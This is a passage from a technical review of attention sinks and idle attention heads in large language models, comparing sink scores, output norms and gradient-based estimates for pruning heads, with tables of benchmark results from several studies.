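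Cunningham and Muça Cirone then shrank the sink's value vectors toward zero in layers 2 to 30 of the same model. Perplexity rose steadily as the vectors shrank, which is good evidence that short vectors can matter together. It is much weaker evidence about single heads, because the experiment changed more than 900 of them at once.

### Do sinks do useful work?

Barbero and colleagues argue that models need sinks to avoid what they call over-mixing. Every attention layer averages information across positions, and over many layers and long texts this can make the vectors at different positions so similar that the model can no longer distinguish the tokens. They derive an upper limit on how strongly one token's starting vector can affect another token's final vector. To calculate it, they multiply the attention weights along each path between the two tokens through the layers, then add up the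 results for all the paths. Attention to the first token in the text leaves less weight for paths between other tokens, which lowers the limit for those tokens.

To test this, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread. The change affected other tokens much more when the prompt had no start marker. They also trained small models with about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent with contexts of 128 tokens and became much more common with longer ones, as the theory predicts. The higher share of strong sinks in larger Llama models also fits the theory, although three models from one family are weak evidence for a trend.

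In a model trained with a start marker always in first place, removing the marker cut the share of sink heads from 91% to almost zero and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Over-mixing would explain this, but so would the model never having seen a text without the marker, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. A model trained without a fixed marker used the first token as a sink instead and reached a loss of 2.70.

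A head with a strong sink isn't necessarily worth keeping, even if over-mixing explains why sinks exist. The sink limits mixing by keeping the head's output small, and deleting the head would limit it just as well. Deletion would also remove anything the head does on other text and any small or constant vector it adds while idle.

### Is the softmax to blame?

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that sinks are unavoidable in one stylized setting, where a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger and zero everywhere else. If the model gives noticeable weight to an ordinary token where the output should be zero, the value matrix has to map that token to nearly zero, and the token's content is then missing from the average at the trigger. The model can avoid this by putting the weight on the first token,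 which isn't part of the average.

Ran-Milo proves that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, any one-layer softmax model with a small enough error must give the first token almost all the weight at every position except the trigger. For deeper models, the result guarantees a sink only at some position in some layer. ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one, can solve the task perfectly with no weight on the first token. Guo and colleagues found that sinks disappeared from their toy model when they replaced softmax with ReLU.

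But the ReLU head still outputs zero everywhere except at the trigger. In this task, the softmax causes the sink but not the idleness, which comes from the task itself.

Experiments with gates suggest the same is true of large models. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's vector. A gate close to 0 makes the output small no matter where the head attends. The table gives results for a model with 15 billion parameters.

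| Design | Weight on first token | Average gate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | none | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each number in the output | 4.8% | 0.116 | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 0.172 | 5.792 |
| Gate that is the same for every input | 36.4% | 0.335 | 5.917 |
| Gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 0.653 | 5.900 |

The last row is the most informative. A gate that can't close leaves the sink almost unchanged, whereas gates that can close nearly eliminate it, and those gates are mostly close to shut. It seems that the models still keep many head outputs small, but without relying on the first token, so attention weights alone would wrongly suggest that few heads are idle. The average gate doesn't measure output size directly, because a model could learn longer value vectors to make up for small gates. Researchers would have to measure output norms after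 the gate to confirm that the outputs are small.

A simpler design adds a constant to the softmax denominator:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

where $s_j$ is the score of token $j$. This is equivalent to adding an imaginary token with score $b$ and a value vector of zero. If every real token scores far below $b$, the real weights add up to almost nothing and so does the output. Qiu and colleagues credit Miller (2023) with changing the denominator and list the approach among those that show promise against sinks. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) made the parameter learnable.

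### Retraining collapsed heads

These designs only help models trained with them from the start. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) tried to restore idle heads in BLOOM, a family of open language models. In four models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, 31% to 44% of the heads gave most of their attention to the first token.

BLOOM uses a position method called ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. In a layer with 16 heads, the formula in the paper gives a penalty per token of distance of about 0.71 for the first head and 0.004 for the last, or about 354 and 2 at a distance of 500 tokens. The collapsed heads are mostly among the later ones, which have milder penalties, although Schallon attributes the collapse to heads with the steepest penalties. A more likely explanation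 is that only heads with mild penalties can attend to the first token from far away and use it as a sink.

To repair a head in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Schallon gave it new random query, key and value matrices and set its output projection to zero so that it would start without disturbing the model. Schallon then trained only the repaired heads. After two rounds, Schallon classed 379 of the 384 heads as healthy, up from 242. Training the collapsed heads without the random restart recovered none of them.

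Here, a head is "healthy" if it gives the first token no more than half its attention on a diagnostic prompt. Schallon didn't measure output norms, so the repaired heads may attend elsewhere without contributing anything useful. The repair improved perplexity on the training text from 16.99 to 15.10 but worsened it from 21.45 to 28.76 on 12 held-out prompts. A version trained on general web text improved from 32.42 to 29.30 on other web text but also got worse on the held-out prompts.

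Some of the improvement may have come from further training on similar text. When Schallon also reinitialized a group of mostly healthy heads, training perplexity fell briefly to 12.70, lower than after repairing the collapsed heads alone. That is hard to explain if the gain came from restoring idle heads.

Schallon argues that collapsed heads are damaged rather than redundant. The experiment shows that their parameters can learn a different attention pattern, but the original heads could still have contributed nothing. Removing them might do no harm, as Sok and colleagues (2026) found on MMLU for heads with high sink scores in other models.

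## Whether heads with small outputs can be removed

The most direct test is to zero the heads with small outputs and count how many questions the model still answers correctly. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran this test on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. A small output was a fairly good sign that a model could do without a head on a particular multiple-choice question. It is much less clear that the same heads can be removed permanently.

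### Skipping low-scoring heads on each question

The researchers used dynamic skipping, which means they chose which heads to zero separately for each question. They compared 12 scores (the six basic measures and their layer-relative versions), each with thresholds that selected up to 30% of the heads. As a control, they zeroed heads at random.

On average, 12.18% of a model's heads could be zeroed while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. When heads were picked by sink score, only 4.61% could be zeroed. In a model with 1,024 heads, those percentages equal about 125 and 47 heads. The layer-relative output norm ranked first on 8 of the 14 models and in the top three on 13.

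The averages were higher on two tests with two options per question, at 21.38% on PIQA and 14.45% on WinoGrande. The share also differed a lot between models. On MMLU, it was 8.34% for OLMo-2-7B and 18.95% for a fine-tuned version of that model.

MMLU has 14,042 test questions, so losing one percentage point means a net loss of about 140 correct answers. A model that newly missed 500 questions and newly answered 360 others correctly would also lose one point, so similar accuracy doesn't mean the model gives the same answers.

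The first version of *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) also tests replacing the selected heads' outputs with random noise of the same mean and standard deviation, instead of zeroing them. On Llama-3.2-3B, more than 11% of the heads could be replaced this way while MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the original, so the information in those outputs evidently wasn't needed. Zeroing still worked better, probably because the output values average close to zero, so zero is nearer to a typical value than a random draw is.

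### Where the output norm beats the sink score

The same version compared the two scores on six models, using average accuracy on MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage). The table shows the largest share of heads that the researchers could zero while keeping that average within 1% of the original.

| Model | Main attention sinks | Sink score | Layer-relative output norm |
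|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | First token | 19.1% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | First token | 17.3% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | First token | 11.8% | 14.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | First token and a later one | 10.3% | 17.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | First token and a later one | 7.4% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Second token | 2.1% | 16.2% |

The output norm leads by at most about three points in models whose main sink is the first token, and by 7 to 18 points in the others. So most of its advantage here comes from finding heads whose sink is another token. A sink score that added up the attention to all of a model's sinks might close much of the gap, but a researcher would first have to find each model's sinks.

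The two scores can give similar results while selecting different heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the thresholds so that each score selected about 14% of the heads on MMLU. Of the heads that either score selected, only 43% were selected by both, compared with 8% when one of the sets was random. Yet the model tolerated the loss of either set about equally well. More heads therefore seem to be removable than either score selects, although only zeroing both sets together would show whether they can all be removed at once.

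The sink score is also less reliable in early layers. The researchers replaced the first token's value vector with zeros in five consecutive layers at once, so that no head in those layers could take anything from that token. Accuracy fell most when the five layers were near the start of the model, and the drop was large in all the Llama models. Zeroing the vector in later layers usually did little harm, except in OLMo-2-7B. An early head that attends mostly to the first token may therefore be collecting something useful from it. If the token's value vector is long in that head, the head's output norm will be high, and pruning by output norm will keep the head.

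### How much depends on the design

The average of 12.18% uses the best score for each model, so no single score achieved it. Someone working with a new model wouldn't know in advance which score would do best, and choosing it on the same questions used to measure success favors scores that did well by chance. For the layer-relative output norm alone, the published figures imply an average between about 8.8% and 12.1%. Even the lower figure is nearly twice the sink score's 4.61%, so this problem affects the 12.18% average more than the comparison with the sink score.

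Setting the thresholds on MMLU questions is a smaller concern, because it doesn't require the correct answers and the thresholds for the layer-relative norm differed little between tests.

The thresholds transfer less well between models. In the first version, a norm threshold of 0.3 selected 1.3% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B and 3.2% in Llama-3.2-3B on the same science test. A sink-score threshold of 0.95 selected 4.2% and 11.2%. The researchers present this as evidence that the norm is more stable, but under both measures the share of heads selected in Llama-3.2-3B is about two and a half times the share in OLMo-2-7B.

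The share of heads that can be removed also depends heavily on how much accuracy loss one accepts. For Llama-3.1-8B, when heads were chosen by output norm, the share on the four tests was 0% with no loss of accuracy, 17.0% with a loss of up to 0.5% and 19.6% with a loss of up to 1%. Accuracy seems to drop slightly as soon as any heads are removed, then stay nearly level for a while as more are removed. Because accuracy changes so little over that range, a chance difference of a few dozen questions can change the removable share by many percentage points.

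The result also depends on which tests are used. For OLMo-2-7B, the output norm alone gave 17.5% on the four tests in the first version of the paper, while the published version gives 8.34% on MMLU. In an average over four tests, a gain on one can also offset a loss on another.

The random control shows that the scores contain some information about which heads matter, but not whether they distinguish individual heads or only layers that are safe to prune. A better control would remove as many heads from each layer as score-based pruning does, but choose them at random within the layer. If pruning by score still worked better, the scores would have to contain information about individual heads.

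The published experiments cover only single forward passes, with no generated text, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested generation on GSM8K math problems in the paper's first version. They could zero 26.8% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 16.0% in OLMo-2-7B and 19.9% in Qwen2.5-7B while staying within 1% of the original accuracy. With the sink score, they could zero 16.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and none in the other two, partly because the thresholds they tried were too high for models that split their attention between two sinks.

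These figures are surprisingly good for a task where errors accumulate, possibly because the choice of heads could change during the answer. A model that stores keys and values usually processes only the newest token at each step. The published code averages the norm over the positions the layer is processing, so it would then score the heads separately for each new token, and a head removed for one token could be used for the next.

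### The effect of fine-tuning

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changed the distributions of head scores but changed the share of heads they could remove. For OLMo-2-7B, that share rose from 8.34% to 18.95%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was lower in the Instruct version than in the original.

These models have almost the same distribution of output norms but tolerate different numbers of head removals, and fine-tuning doesn't change that number in a consistent direction. The output norm therefore doesn't measure importance, since heads with the same layer-relative score can matter more in one model than in another.

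One explanation is that fine-tuning changes the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two answers. If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.40 and answer B 0.38, a tiny disturbance could reverse their order. If fine-tuning raises A to 0.70 and lowers B to 0.10, the same disturbance would leave the answer unchanged, even if the heads did the same thing as before. Measuring the change in the probabilities instead of the accuracy would test this explanation. Part of the difference could also be due to chance, given how flat the accuracy curve can be.

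Heads can become inactive during pretraining and later become active again. In the first version, the researchers followed OLMo-2-7B through 109 checkpoints saved during training on up to 4 trillion tokens. Fewer than 0.1% of its heads were inactive before 5 billion tokens. The inactive share peaked at around 55 billion tokens and then mostly declined, to 16.5% in the final model. Head 13 in layer 15 became inactive early on but was active again by about 2 trillion tokens.

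### Few heads are idle on every question

Deleting heads requires a single list of heads to remove that works for every input. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues counted how often each head's layer-relative norm fell below 0.478 on the MMLU test questions. The table shows their counts as shares of all heads.

| Model | Inactive on at least 95% of questions | In between | Inactive on at most about 3% |
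|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.6% | 34.5% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 22.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.4% | 19.7% | 76.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.8% | 33.2% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 17.3% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.9% | 24.5% | 73.6% |

At this threshold, the rule classifies about 14% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B (roughly 143) as inactive on an average question. But only 46 heads are inactive on at least 95% of the questions, and none are inactive on all of them. In OLMo-2-7B, 16.5% of the heads are inactive on an average question and 2.8% are almost always inactive. A model can therefore skip several times as many heads on an average question as are reliably inactive, even within one test whose questions all have the same format.

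An engineer could still delete heads that are idle on most inputs and accept some damage on the rest, but the counts don't show how much damage.

### Removing heads permanently by sink score

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested permanently removing heads, but ranked them by sink score instead of output norm. They used Llama-3.1-8B, two of Google's Gemma-3 models and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

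They began by removing one head at a time from three of the models and measuring MMLU accuracy. Removing a head with a high sink score made almost no difference. Removing a low-scoring head sometimes lowered accuracy noticeably, particularly in Gemma-3-4B, which has only 272 heads, but in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B it usually made little difference either. A high sink score was thus a good sign that a single head was safe to remove, but a low score was a poor guide to whether the model needed the head.

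Llama-3.1-8B was an exception in its earliest layers, where sink scores were high and removing heads sometimes lowered accuracy. This fits the evidence that the first token carries useful information in those layers.

Sok and colleagues' definition of a sink head also requires that removing the head be harmless, so the claim that sink heads are redundant is partly circular. Their pruning experiments avoid this problem because they rank heads using only attention weights.

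For those experiments, they calculated sink scores on MMLU questions without solved examples, then zeroed the output-projection weights of the highest-scoring heads. They left the first and last layers alone and did no further training. For comparison, they also used two other methods to choose which heads to remove: Mag-SP, which is based on how small the weights are, and Wanda-SP, which also accounts for the size of the weights' inputs. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests.

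| Model | Pruning ratio | Original | Sink score | Wanda-SP | Mag-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.125 | 0.648 | 0.641 | 0.594 | 0.543 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.125 | 0.673 | 0.669 | 0.647 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.125 | 0.649 | 0.643 | 0.618 | 0.502 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.25 | 0.648 | 0.624 | 0.464 | 0.463 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.25 | 0.716 | 0.694 | 0.573 | 0.546 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 0.673 | 0.631 | 0.572 | 0.403 |
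| Qwen3-4B | 0.25 | 0.649 | 0.602 | 0.565 | 0.415 |

The sink score did best in every row. At a ratio of 0.125, it cost less than one percentage point on each model.

Pruning by sink score harmed the prediction of ordinary text more than Wanda-SP did in two models. At a pruning ratio of 0.125, perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 7.71 to 11.25 with the sink score and to 8.50 with Wanda-SP. In Qwen3-4B, it rose from 17.31 to 19.87 with the sink score and to 18.48 with Wanda-SP. One possible reason is that the sink scores came from MMLU questions, so the ranking may suit exam questions better than encyclopedia text.

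The methods may also have removed different parts of the model. Sok and colleagues say that every method used the same removal operation, but they describe Wanda-SP as deleting "whole heads and channels". If the two comparison methods also deleted channels in the feed-forward networks, their larger losses would be weak evidence about which method chooses heads better.

### What the pruning ratio counts

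The paper doesn't define the pruning ratio for heads, but for Gemma-3-4B a ratio of 0.125 probably means removing one head from each of 32 layers. At that ratio, the average overlap between the heads that two methods removed was 0.2188, 0.1250 or 0.3438, depending on the pair of methods. These numbers are 7/32, 4/32 and 11/32, as one would expect if each method removed exactly one head per layer and the overlap was the share of layers in which both removed the same head.

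Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers with eight heads each, and the researchers removed no heads from two of those layers. A ratio of 0.125 therefore appears to mean that they removed one head from each of the other 32 layers, or 11.8% of the model's 272 heads. The overlaps for Gemma-3-12B fit the same pattern, with two of 16 heads removed from each of 46 layers.

This makes the ratio close to the share of all heads, so it is roughly comparable with the percentages of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. It also means that the method removes heads even from layers where none has a strong sink. A single ranking for the whole model might work better or worse.

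Elsewhere in the paper, the same ratio describes much larger removals. The table shows three experiments on Gemma-3-4B, all labeled 0.125.

| What the researchers removed | Amount | Multiple-choice average (originally 0.648) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Probably 1 of 8 in each of 32 layers | 0.641 |
| Whole layers, including feed-forward networks | 4 of 34 | 0.589 |
| Attention only, from whole layers | 23 of 34 | 0.331 |

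In the last experiment, the researchers removed attention from two thirds of the layers to match the number of parameters in four whole layers, and the model performed close to chance. But Saikumar and Varghese lost little accuracy when they removed attention from two fifths of the layers of LLaMA-13B. The difference may come from the model or the ranking, though a model does need attention in some of its layers.

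Removing whole layers by their average sink score beat the other methods on three of the four models. On Llama-3.1-8B at a ratio of 0.25, removing layers from the end of the model did better, with 0.426 against 0.390. The paper's speed gains, 7–13% at a ratio of 0.125 and 20–25% at 0.25, come from removing whole layers rather than zeroing heads.

### Much larger losses in generated answers

In the first version of their paper, Sok and colleagues tested pruned models only on perplexity and multiple-choice questions, and reported performance close to the original "even under aggressive pruning". The latest version adds tests with generated answers and limits the claim to low and moderate pruning ratios. The table shows results before and after removing heads by sink score at a ratio of 0.125. HumanEval tests writing short computer programs, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

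| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.392 → 0.263 | 0.348 → 0.341 | 0.605 → 0.588 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.715 → 0.667 | 0.427 → 0.402 | 0.747 → 0.714 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.491 → 0.445 | 0.366 → 0.329 | 0.704 → 0.634 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.861 → 0.317 | 0.750 → 0.543 | 0.442 → 0.376 |

Removing about one head in eight cut Qwen3-4B's correct answers on GSM8K by almost two thirds but lowered its multiple-choice average only from 0.649 to 0.643. Gemma-3-12B kept 93% of its GSM8K accuracy at the same pruning ratio, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

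Accumulating errors could explain a loss of this size, since Qwen3-4B kept about 37% of its accuracy, the same share as in the earlier illustration with one spoiled token in a hundred. They can't be the whole explanation, because programs are also many tokens long, and Gemma-3-4B lost a third of its correct answers on GSM8K but hardly any on HumanEval. Some of the deleted heads may have been needed for arithmetic but not for the other tests.

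The comparison methods did much worse on GSM8K. After pruning with Wanda-SP, Qwen3-4B scored 0.188 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.150. After pruning with Mag-SP, all four models scored 0.040 or below. On TriviaQA, however, Wanda-SP did better than the sink score on both Qwen3-4B (0.408) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.687).

The sink-score method also did worse on long documents. It lowered scores for summaries of government reports from 0.302 to 0.237 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.300 to 0.235 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.270 to 0.140 for Gemma-3-4B. Llama-3.1-8B's score on questions about scientific papers stayed at 0.134, but that score was low before pruning.

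### Where the two studies disagree

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that the sink score misses many inactive heads that output norms find. Sok and colleagues conclude that the sink score is a better guide than measures based on weights or activations. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because neither study includes the other's main comparison. The first didn't test Mag-SP or Wanda-SP, and the second didn't test the output norm.

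The sink-score results are compatible on Llama-3.1-8B, the one model the two studies share. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero 8.56% of its heads by sink score before MMLU accuracy fell by more than 1%. Sok and colleagues removed nearly 12%, and accuracy fell about two points, from 0.653 to 0.634.

Wanda-SP is the closest that the second study comes to an output norm. It scores each number $j$ that enters a weight matrix $W$ as

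$$S_j = \Big(\sum_i \lvert W_{ij}\rvert\Big)\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where $X_j$ contains the values of that number over all the calibration tokens. The numbers that enter the output projection are the head outputs. Applied there, Wanda-SP multiplies the size of each entry of a head output by the total size of the weights that carry it into the residual stream. This resembles the norm of the projected head output, except that it ignores cancellation. If a head output has two entries that are always equal, and the projection adds one and subtracts the other, the head contributes nothing to the stream but can still get a high Wanda-SP score.

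The overlap figures also suggest that the sink score is related to Wanda-SP and the layer-relative norm. On Llama-3.1-8B, the heads selected by the sink score and Wanda-SP had an overlap of 0.38 at a ratio of 0.125. The sink score and the layer-relative norm had an overlap of 0.43 when each selected 14% of the heads. Chance would give about 0.07. Mag-SP's overlap with the sink score was only 0.08, so small weights barely predict which heads have strong sinks.

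The poor results of Wanda-SP are therefore weak evidence against using the output norm for permanent pruning, and no evidence against using it to choose which heads to skip on a particular input. A head's attention pattern may be more stable across inputs than the size of its output. Sok and colleagues found that heads with high sink scores kept them as texts grew from short snippets to about 1,000 tokens, and their examples suggest that patterns also stay similar when the content changes. If this holds generally, sink scores from a calibration set could be a better way to choose which heads to remove permanently, even though the output norm is the better guide on any one input.

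The GSM8K results for Llama-3.1-8B show most directly what is missing.

| Score | Heads chosen during each run | Heads removed permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Sink score | 16.8% removable with a loss of up to 1% | About 12% removed, loss of 4.6 percentage points |
| Layer-relative output norm | 26.8% removable with a loss of up to 1% | Neither study tested this |

With the sink score, permanent removal did more damage even though it affected fewer heads. This suggests that choosing different heads for each input matters a great deal. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompts had five solved examples in one study and eight in the other, and permanent removal took heads from nearly every layer. But both studies used the same model, the same test and essentially the same score.

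A decisive experiment would fill in the empty cell and repeat the whole comparison on Qwen3-4B, where permanent removal did the most harm. Researchers would rank heads by sink score, output norm, projected output norm and Wanda-SP on the same calibration texts, and remove the same number from each layer. They would compare removing a fixed list of heads with choosing heads again for each input, using random choices within each layer as a control. The tests should include long generated answers, and the models should include some whose sink isn't the first token, such as Qwen2.5-7B.

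If permanently removing heads by output norm also ruined Qwen3-4B's arithmetic, but choosing which heads to remove separately for each input did not, the heads would be idle on only some inputs. If permanent removal by output norm preserved the arithmetic, the problem would be that the sink score selects the wrong heads. If even choosing separately for each input ruined the arithmetic, output norm would be a poor guide to which heads this model needs in a long calculation.

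## The size of a head's output and its effect on the prediction

The zeroing experiments show how well the output norm predicts the effect of removing a head, but not why a small output should have a small effect, or when it won't. A first-order approximation partly explains this. Under it, the effect depends on the length of the head's output, which is all the norm measures, but also on how sensitive the loss is at that point in the model and on the angle between the output and the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

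### A first-order estimate

Write $z$ for the projected head output at one position, and $L(z)$ for the model's loss, the negative log-probability of the correct token. The gradient $g$ has one entry for each entry of $z$, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that entry increases. For a small change $\delta$ in the head's output,

$$L(z+\delta) \approx L(z) + g\cdot\delta$$

Removing the head means setting $\delta = -z$, so

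$$L(0) - L(z) \approx -\,g\cdot z = -\,\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Over a whole text, the estimate is the sum of these terms over all positions. When $g\cdot z$ is negative, the head was lowering the loss and removing it does harm.

A cosine is at most 1, so the estimated effect is at most $\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert$. An output with a small norm therefore guarantees a small estimated effect only where the gradient is bounded, and the gradient varies between texts, positions and layers.

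Heads in the same layer add their outputs to the same sum, so in most transformers they all have the same gradient at a given position. Their estimated effects differ only because of the length of each head's output and its angle to the gradient. This is a good reason to compare heads within a layer, as the layer-relative norm does. If the angles were also similar, the norm after projection would rank the heads of a layer roughly by estimated effect.

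But the cosine between a head's output and the gradient can vary widely from head to head. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in magnitude. A head whose output has a cosine of 0.3 with the gradient would have about 19 times the estimated effect of a head with an equally long output in a random direction.

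### Four cases where the norm misleads

| Case | Head output | Gradient | Size of the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long output at right angles to the gradient | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Short output in a sensitive direction | (0.1, 0) | (50, 0) | 5 |
| Two long outputs that cancel | (5, 0) and (-5, 0) | (1, 0) | 5 for each head, 0 for both together |
| Long output that never varies | (4, 0) on every text | (1, 0) | 4 if zero replaces it, 0 if its average does |

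The gradients in the top two rows differ, so those heads would have to be in different layers or at different positions. Even within a layer, a head with a smaller output can have a larger estimated effect because of its direction. Where the gradient is (0, 2), a head with output (0, 0.5) has an estimated effect of 1, while a head with output (3, 0), which is six times as long, has an estimated effect of 0.

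Cancellation happens in real models. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that six of the eight heads in the third layer of a small four-layer language model write roughly the opposite of what one head in the first layer wrote, together removing about 91% of its output. When the researchers hid the early head's output from the value inputs of those six heads, most of the removal stopped, so the later heads respond to the early one. Zeroing the early head would therefore also shrink the vectors that oppose it, and the final residual stream would change less than one would expect from the norm of the early head's output. The layers in between could still have used that output before the later heads removed most of it.

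In one direct test, the norm predicted little about the harm from removing a head. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) used four measures, including the activation norm and the norm of the output projection, to predict the harm from removing each of the 32 heads in one layer of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Together, the measures explained 15% of the variation, and none was statistically significant. That is about what chance would produce, since four irrelevant measures would explain 13% on average with only 32 heads. With so few heads, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

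One head in that layer did 2.8 times as much harm as heads with similar activation norms, but only 1.2 times as much as heads with similar output-projection norms. We would expect this if the projection matters to the size of the effect, though the result comes from a single head.

The narrative study by Liu and colleagues also gives weak support to the norm as a measure of a head's importance. They chose heads whose output norm rose with how story-like a text was, removed them, and checked whether the loss rose more on story-like texts. The correlation was -0.01 for two heads in GPT-2, 0.13 for three in Gemma-2-2B and 0.27 for 28 in Llama-3.1-8B. It was between 0.65 and 0.84 for sets of neurons chosen by their activations, but each set contained thousands of neurons, so the comparison is uneven. Still, a head whose output norm is larger on some kind of text doesn't necessarily matter much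 more there.

### The gradient score

Michel and colleagues reached the same inner product from the mask variable $\xi_i$ that multiplies each head's output. Suppose $\xi_i$ could take any value between 0 and 1. The loss depends on it only through the vectors $\xi_i z_{i,t}$, where $z_{i,t}$ is the projected output of head $i$ at position $t$. By the chain rule, the derivative at $\xi_i = 1$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_i} = \sum_t g_t\cdot z_{i,t}$$

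Removing the head lowers $\xi_i$ by 1, so the estimated change in the loss is minus this derivative. The gradient score is its absolute value, averaged over texts $x$:

$$I_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_i}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\sum_t g_t\cdot z_{i,t}\right|$$

The gradient score is the same whether one uses the head's output before or after projection, provided the gradient is for the same vector. The rescaling that can distort the norm before projection therefore doesn't change the gradient score.

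Michel and colleagues call the absolute value "crucial". If removing a head raises the loss by 2 on one text and lowers it by 2 on another, the signed average is 0, although the head strongly affects both predictions. With absolute values, the average is 2. The formula still sums over the positions within a text before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects at different positions can cancel.

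The absolute value also discards the sign of a head's effect. A head that reliably makes predictions worse therefore gets a high score, so pruning by this score keeps it. Signs also matter when heads are removed together. In the table's third case, the signed estimates of 5 and -5 correctly add up to 0, but both heads get high gradient scores.

### Where a first-order estimate fails

Removing a whole head isn't a small change, and the loss isn't a straight line. For a removal, the error of the first-order estimate is

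$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,z^\top H z + \text{higher-order terms}$$

where the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how quickly the gradient itself changes. Return to the long output (3, 0) at right angles to the gradient. If the loss has a second derivative of 1 in that direction, removing the head raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 3^2 = 4.5$, not 0. For an output of (0.3, 0), the increase would be only 0.045. The quadratic term shrinks with the square of the length, so the norm is useful after all, as a guide to how far one can trust the gradient.

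Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, derived an upper limit on the loss increase that has both parts. For a set $R$ of removed heads, the limit is

$$\Delta L \;\le\; \sum_{i\in R} I_i + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{i\in R}\lVert Z_i\rVert^2$$

where $\beta$ is the largest curvature and $\lVert Z_i\rVert^2$ adds up the squared norms of the head output over all positions. They argue that the gradient term usually dominates. Their numerical value for $\beta$, however, treats the result of the output projection as if it gave the answer probabilities directly, with no layers in between.

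Those later layers seem to be the main problem. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied attribution patching, which uses the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing a component's activation with its value on another prompt. With zero as the replacement, this is the estimate above. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature at the component, and that one hardly predicted the other. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the error on the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 20% on two tasks and 53% on recalling facts.

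One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by the gradient estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. Adding the quadratic term moved the head up to 12th. In one small model, however, the changes were so large that the quadratic term raised the error from 22% to 47%, and the researchers had to split the change into several steps.

#### Confident predictions

The gradient can also vanish because the model is already nearly certain. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the correct one leads by a margin of $m$ in its logit, the score that the softmax converts into a probability. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. If $m$ is 10 and a single head supplies all of it, the slope of the loss is about 0.000045, so the estimated increase in loss from removing the head is 0.00045. The true increase is 0.69, about 1,500 times as large, because the model would be left guessing between the two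 answers. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that the gradient toward the correct answer contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is that answer's probability. Estimating the effect on the margin instead of the loss would correctly give 10 here.

Another remedy is to average the gradient along the path from zero to the full output. In this example, the average slope times 10 gives exactly 0.69. In *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) applied this to BERT's attention weights, using 20 steps from zero to their actual values. For pruning, the resulting head rankings were competitive with those from the gradient score. They scaled all the heads in a layer together, so their method doesn't exactly measure the effect of zeroing one head.

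#### Effects that nearly cancel

A head can affect the answer directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is -9.5, the total is 0.5. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 5% would make it -9.975 and the total 0.025, which is 20 times too small. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified this near-cancellation as one of two common reasons why gradient estimates miss important components. The other is a softmax that already gives one token almost all the weight, so its gradient is close to zero. Their fix for near-cancellation repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer.

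#### Good at the top of the ranking, weaker lower down

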